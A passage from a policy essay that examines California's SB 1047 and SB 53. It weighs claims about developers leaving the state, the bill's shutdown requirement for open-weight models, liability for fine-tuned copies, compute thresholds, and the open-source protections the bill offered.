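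The California Legislature's final text of SB 1047 still set no geographical limit on who counted as a "developer." After the veto, Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reported that the rules would have applied to any company doing business in California that met the other conditions.

Neither side had good evidence about whether companies would leave. Wiener pointed to San Francisco's recovery after people had declared Miami and Austin the new centres of technology, and said that predictions of companies fleeing regulation "never" come true, but he gave no figures. a16z said that California ranked ninth among the states for new technology businesses in 2023 and that San Francisco and San Jose had both lost technology jobs. It also listed companies that had moved their headquarters or built large sites elsewhere, including Tesla and Apple. None of this isolates the effect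 of regulation, let alone of a law on AI safety.

Its other example was Apple and Meta withholding AI products from the European Union. This shows that companies sometimes stay out of a market because of its rules, but neither company was moving its headquarters to escape them. The example is therefore closer to Wiener's account of how the bill would work than to the founders'.

Investors repeatedly predicted that the bill would drive developers out of California. The National Venture Capital Association's *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024) said that compliance would weigh most heavily on small teams and encourage developers to relocate, and that "even a slight migration" could reduce state revenue. But small teams would rarely have had to comply. Only the few companies able to spend $100 million on training a model had a direct reason to leave, and they would have had to weigh the cost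 of compliance against losing Californian staff and perhaps Californian customers.

### The veto and SB 53

The threshold was central to the veto. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

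This resembles the founders' second objection, but they would not have liked the obvious remedy, a law based on risk. If small models can be as dangerous as large ones, such a law might cover many more startups than SB 1047 did. Newsom instead asked for rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. He also said that there was a problem to solve and that California might need to act alone, and he agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe.

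On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed Wiener's replacement, SB 53. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written shortly before the bill passed, the bill keeps the threshold of 10^26 FLOP but replaces the $100 million cost test with a division of developers by revenue. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliates, must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Smaller developers above the computing threshold have lighter duties, mainly publishing a short report on each model and reporting serious safety incidents.

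SB 53 also applies only to models trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A search-ranking system would not qualify however much computing it used, so the founders' Google example does not apply to SB 53. But the new law could cover some startups that SB 1047 would not have. As computing gets cheaper, a company might train a model with 10^26 FLOP for $20 million. It would have had no duties under SB 1047, but it would have reporting duties under SB 53. The Department of Technology advises on the thresholds, but only the Legislature can change them.

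The new law's penalties are much smaller than SB 1047's, with a maximum of $1 million, cut from $10 million during the bill's passage. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer is therefore protected if an honest forecast with reasonable grounds turns out to be wrong, but may face a civil penalty for a sincere but careless one.

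Anthropic supported SB 53. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless amended. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection does not mention Y Combinator in its summary of these positions, so it is unclear from the summary whether YC took one.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047, so nobody could test the prediction that it would make companies leave. In his veto message, he wrote that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California. The California Governor's Office gave the same figure a year later in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), which could mean that none had left or that nobody had updated the count. The office also reported that California had 15.7% of US job advertisements for AI work in 2024, compared with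 8.8% in Texas, and that Bay Area companies received more than half of the world's venture funding for AI startups that year. These figures show that the state was in a strong position before SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Even good data on departures since then would be weak evidence about SB 1047, because that bill had heavier penalties than SB 53 and would have prohibited the release of some models.

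## Whether the shutdown rule would have banned open-source AI

As Wiener quotes it, the founders' warning of a "de facto ban on open-source AI development" was about both the safety evaluations and the kill switch.

A company that runs a model on its own servers can turn it off. If it publishes the model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model responds), other people can copy them to their own machines, where the company cannot turn the model off. If a law required the company to be able to stop every copy, the company could comply only by never publishing the weights. The founders' reasoning is sound if the bill required control over other people's copies.

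### Which copies a developer had to be able to stop

The July text of SB 1047, which kept the June wording, defines a full shutdown as stopping "any of" three things: the training of a covered model, "a covered model", and "all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer". It also counts an unmodified copy of a covered model as a derivative.

Suppose Meta had trained and published a covered model, and a student had downloaded it. If the student's file counts as an unmodified copy, it is a derivative that Meta does not control, and the shutdown duty does not apply to it. If the file counts as a covered model itself, the duty applies and Meta cannot comply.

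Wiener read the definition as exempting the student's copy. So did the staff of the Assembly privacy committee, who wrote in their June analysis that the open-source community could "rest easy". But a16z argued that the duty applied to every covered model, "whether in the control of the developer or not", and that the requirement of developer control applied only to derivatives.

a16z's reading follows the grammar, but it makes part of the definition pointless. If "a covered model" already included every copy in the world, the drafters had no reason to limit unmodified copies to those the developer controlled. Courts generally avoid readings like that. a16z's own letter says they interpret unclear provisions by looking at context, purpose and legislative history, and the committee's analysis is legislative history that plainly supports Wiener. He would probably have won in court, though a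 company about to spend $100 million on training might not have wanted to depend on it.

Brookings labels several of the opponents' claims misrepresentations, but it found Stanford AI researcher Fei-Fei Li's claim that the kill switch would destroy open-source AI "more ambiguous". It thought the unqualified words "a covered model" seemed to include published models, while the clause on derivatives seemed to exclude them. Lovely, in *Lies and deception*, calls Li's claim false and points out that a16z had invested in her company. But the article relies on Wiener's account of the bill and does not examine the definition, so Brookings is the better guide here.

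a16z had two further complaints about the kill switch, both weaker. Because the capability had to exist before training began, the firm said, and nobody could know by then whether a model would be covered, every model would need a switch. But a company that is about to use 10^26 FLOP has to reserve the chips first, and the bill priced them at the start of training. The firm also feared that hackers would exploit kill switches as they exploit backdoors in encryption. That would be a serious risk if developers had to hide a switch inside the model. The committee's staff had explained that developers could build the capability into the hardware that trains or runs the model, and a company that can stop its own servers has no need to put anything in the file it publishes.

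In August the Assembly amended the shutdown rule to refer to "a covered model controlled by a developer", which settles the argument in Wiener's favour. The California Legislature's final text also replaces "any of" with "all of", because the older wording could have let a developer comply by being able to stop only the training. A developer carrying out a shutdown would also have had to consider whether it might disrupt critical infrastructure.

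### The version before 20 June

The founders may have been reading an older version of the bill, but it gives their argument little support. Before the June amendments, a full shutdown meant stopping a covered model and all its copies on computers in the "custody, control, or possession" of the developer or of anyone operating a computing cluster, so a copy on a student's laptop was exempt.

The mention of clusters was a bigger problem because, read literally, it required a developer to be able to stop copies running in somebody else's data centre. An exception removed most of this problem. It covered any model obtained under a licence that was neither granted at the licensor's discretion nor separately negotiated, such as an ordinary open-source licence, which anyone can accept. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that the exception was hard to interpret and did not go far enough.

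Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill*, a blog post about an earlier version of the bill, called the claim that it would literally ban open-source AI one of the "dumb" objections. The post interpreted the shutdown requirement as covering only copies the company still possessed.

| Version | What a full shutdown had to stop | A published copy on a stranger's computer |
|---|---|---|
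| Before 20 June | All copies held by the developer or a cluster operator, except those under standard licences | Exempt |
| June and July texts | Training, "a covered model", and derivatives the developer controls | Disputed, probably exempt |
| Final text | Training, and covered models and derivatives the developer controls | Exempt |

Wiener wrote that he had amended the bill to make the exemption "crystal clear", but the June amendment made it less clear by dropping the words about custody and control that had applied to the covered model itself. He also believed the bill had never required developers to be able to shut down derivatives outside their control. He was nearly right, except in the case of models released under a negotiated licence, because of the old clause on clusters. Brookings overlooks that clause when it says that earlier versions "unambiguously" required developer control.

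### Responsibility for altered copies

The founders had a better argument about the safety evaluations, which they mentioned alongside the kill switch. The July text limited several duties, including the duty to report safety incidents, to derivatives "controlled by the developer". It did not put that limit on the two duties that matter most for open models. Developers had to put reasonable safeguards in place to prevent derivatives from causing or enabling critical harm, no matter who held them. They also could not release a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that it *or a derivative* could cause or enable such harm. Their tests had to account for later modifications, which the bill defined to include removing a model's safeguards.

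Suppose two companies have equally capable models that could help someone make a biological weapon, and both companies have trained their models to refuse. One company sells access over the internet, so it can watch for suspicious requests, close accounts and fix weaknesses as it finds them. The other publishes its model's weights, and a user removes the refusals by fine-tuning.

Brookings says that a committed person could do this to the leading open models of 2024 in 45 minutes, for less than $2.50. Under the June and July texts, and at the computing prices assumed earlier, that person would have had to spend about $42 million before taking over responsibility as the developer. Until then, the company that published the model would have had to plan for what the altered copy could do.

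Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* applies this argument to Meta. Meta trained its Llama models to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks and bomb-making, but it probably could not stop other people from undoing that training. The article suggests that Meta's only way to comply might have been not to release the weights. Reason also expected developers to keep their models closed, because the bill gave no concrete guidance on which safeguards would protect them from a lawsuit.

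Tech Policy Press' *California's AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech* concedes that nothing in the bill expressly prohibited open technology, but it exaggerates when it says the bill required "the impossible" from open-source developers. The bill required reasonable safeguards, which did not have to be permanent, and a developer could publish any model that would be little help in causing a catastrophe even with its refusals removed. The bill prohibited the open release of models that would be dangerous without their refusals, including some that a company might have been allowed to offer through its own servers. The restriction would have affected more open models as their capabilities grew.

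Some opponents made this narrower argument. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*, which addresses the bill's text as it stood before 20 June, accepts that the bill would not ban any existing open-source model, but predicts "a gradual legislated phasing out" of open models near the frontier. Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended* makes a similar prediction about the August version, specifying that it means "the frontiers of the future".

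Context Fund's *Analysis of the 7/3 Revision of SB 1047* based its objection on another clause, which it described as a requirement to prevent downstream modifications. The clause was about cybersecurity and covered only "unsafe" modifications, but its wording had the same flaw as the shutdown definition. It applied to "the covered model" and to derivatives the developer controlled, and the August amendments added words about control to the shutdown rule but not to this clause. A developer would therefore still have had to rely on Wiener's argument about unmodified copies.

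### The replies to this objection

Supporters of the bill could answer that a developer should not escape responsibility by publishing a model whose safeguards are easy to remove. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the original developer of a lightly fine-tuned model did most of the work and should bear the consequences. He says that ending this responsibility as soon as anyone fine-tuned the model would be much like having no rules for open models, because developers could add precautions that are "trivial to undo". This is a good reply to the claim that the rule was unfair, but anyone who makes it must also accept that some open releases should not happen.

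*Blenders Versus Bombs*, an article opposing the bill, says there is no known defence against fine-tuning that removes an open model's safety training, but adds that people also trick closed models into giving harmful answers. However, the owner of a closed model can correct the weakness afterwards, while the publisher of an open one cannot recall the copies.

The bill's definition of critical harm excluded harm from public information, which would have given open developers some protection. For example, the exclusion would have covered a Meta model that repeated a chemistry textbook. The July text specified that the public source could not be another covered model. Otherwise, once one company's model had published dangerous instructions, every later company could have claimed the exclusion for the same instructions. The exclusion applied only to information, so it would not have helped the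 developer of a model that could carry out a cyberattack by itself.

Brookings offers a different reply, that the bill did not matter to open releases if existing law already imposed a similar duty of care. That is reasonable for lawsuits after an injury. But a negligence claim does not usually stop a company from publishing something before anyone is hurt. The bill prohibited the release itself, and under the final text the Attorney General could have gone to court to enforce that prohibition in advance.

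None of the versions of the bill defined an "unreasonable" risk or specified whether a developer could weigh the benefits of open release against the danger. R Street's coalition thought these benefits were considerable and mentioned the role of open models in safety research. A developer would have needed to know before release whether these benefits counted, but could not have been sure.

The August amendments eased the release rule. Under the June and July texts, the test was whether a model or derivative "can" cause or enable critical harm. The final text changed this to whether it "will" cause or materially enable such harm, which made the likelihood of harm more important than the bare capability. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* gives developers' inability to foresee every harm as one reason for the accompanying move to "reasonable care". The drafting slip over the $10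 million minimum might have helped open developers even more, since a copy altered for $2.50 would not, on a literal reading, have been a fine-tuned derivative. However, developers would still have had to test for such modifications, and a court might well have rejected that reading.

### Open models near the threshold

All these duties applied only to covered models, and no open model was covered in 2024. The committee's staff estimated in June that the most advanced models used about a tenth of the computing needed to be covered.

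Llama 3.1 405B, one of a16z's examples, was the open model closest to the bill's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. It stayed below that threshold, so neither Meta nor anyone who downloaded and modified it would have had duties for it under the bill.

According to *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047*, an earlier, harsher version of the bill also covered models that performed as well as one trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2024 would have. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing, so that test would have covered more and more open models, including cheap ones. The bill no longer contained the test by June.

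The remaining threshold would not have protected the largest open developers for long. At the growth rate a16z cited, a successor to Llama 3.1 405B would have passed 10^26 FLOP during 2025. This projection assumes that open developers followed the general trend in training compute, but they might have fallen behind it or chosen more efficient methods. Still, a company with Meta's budget had good reason to expect the bill to cover its next model or the one after.

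This also mattered to the founders, because a startup that builds on Llama loses its supply of free models if Meta decides to stop publishing them. Tech Policy Press expected the loss of free models to leave the United States dependent on a few companies' paid services.

### The protections Wiener listed

Wiener told the two firms that he had written and amended the bill "to offer protections for open source". He mentioned a new advisory council, a seat on the board that would oversee the Frontier Model Division, and a requirement to consult the open-source community when making regulations.

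The Division would have appointed the council, which the July text calls an advisory committee. It had three tasks:

- To write guidelines on evaluating open-source models that *lacked* the ability to cause or enable critical harm.
- To advise the Legislature on incentives, including tax credits, for developers of open-source models that were *not* covered.
- To advise the Division on future policies and legislation affecting open-source development.

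Only the council's advice on future policy could have helped the developer of a covered open model, and the Division was free to ignore it. The tax credits would have needed a separate law. Wiener said the council's job was to "advocate for and support" open-source development, but the bill did not require it to advocate for anyone.

The board seat mattered more because the board supervised the Division, but it was one of five seats and had no veto. The Governor would have chosen the member, subject to Senate confirmation. The consultation on computing thresholds could have influenced how many open models the bill covered, but none of these provisions exempted developers of open models from any duty.

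a16z was therefore right that the bill contained no specific protections for open models, if protection means a lighter rule. It was wrong to say that the advisory committee could only add to their burdens. The committee could just as easily have advised the state to relax its rules. The firm also feared that courts would treat the committee's guidelines as a measure of reasonable conduct, which was possible but unlikely to matter much, because the guidelines were for models that could not cause critical harm in the first place.

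The final text enlarged the board to nine members, at least one of them from the open-source community, according to Zvi's *Guide to SB 1047*. Because the board now had to approve any change to the thresholds, that member would have had a vote on which models the bill covered.

CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster that Wiener left out of his list, may have been the most useful thing the bill offered open developers. According to the August overview, it was meant to support open-source and academic researchers who could not afford large amounts of computing. But the final text provided only for a consortium to plan it, and even that depended on funding from the Legislature.
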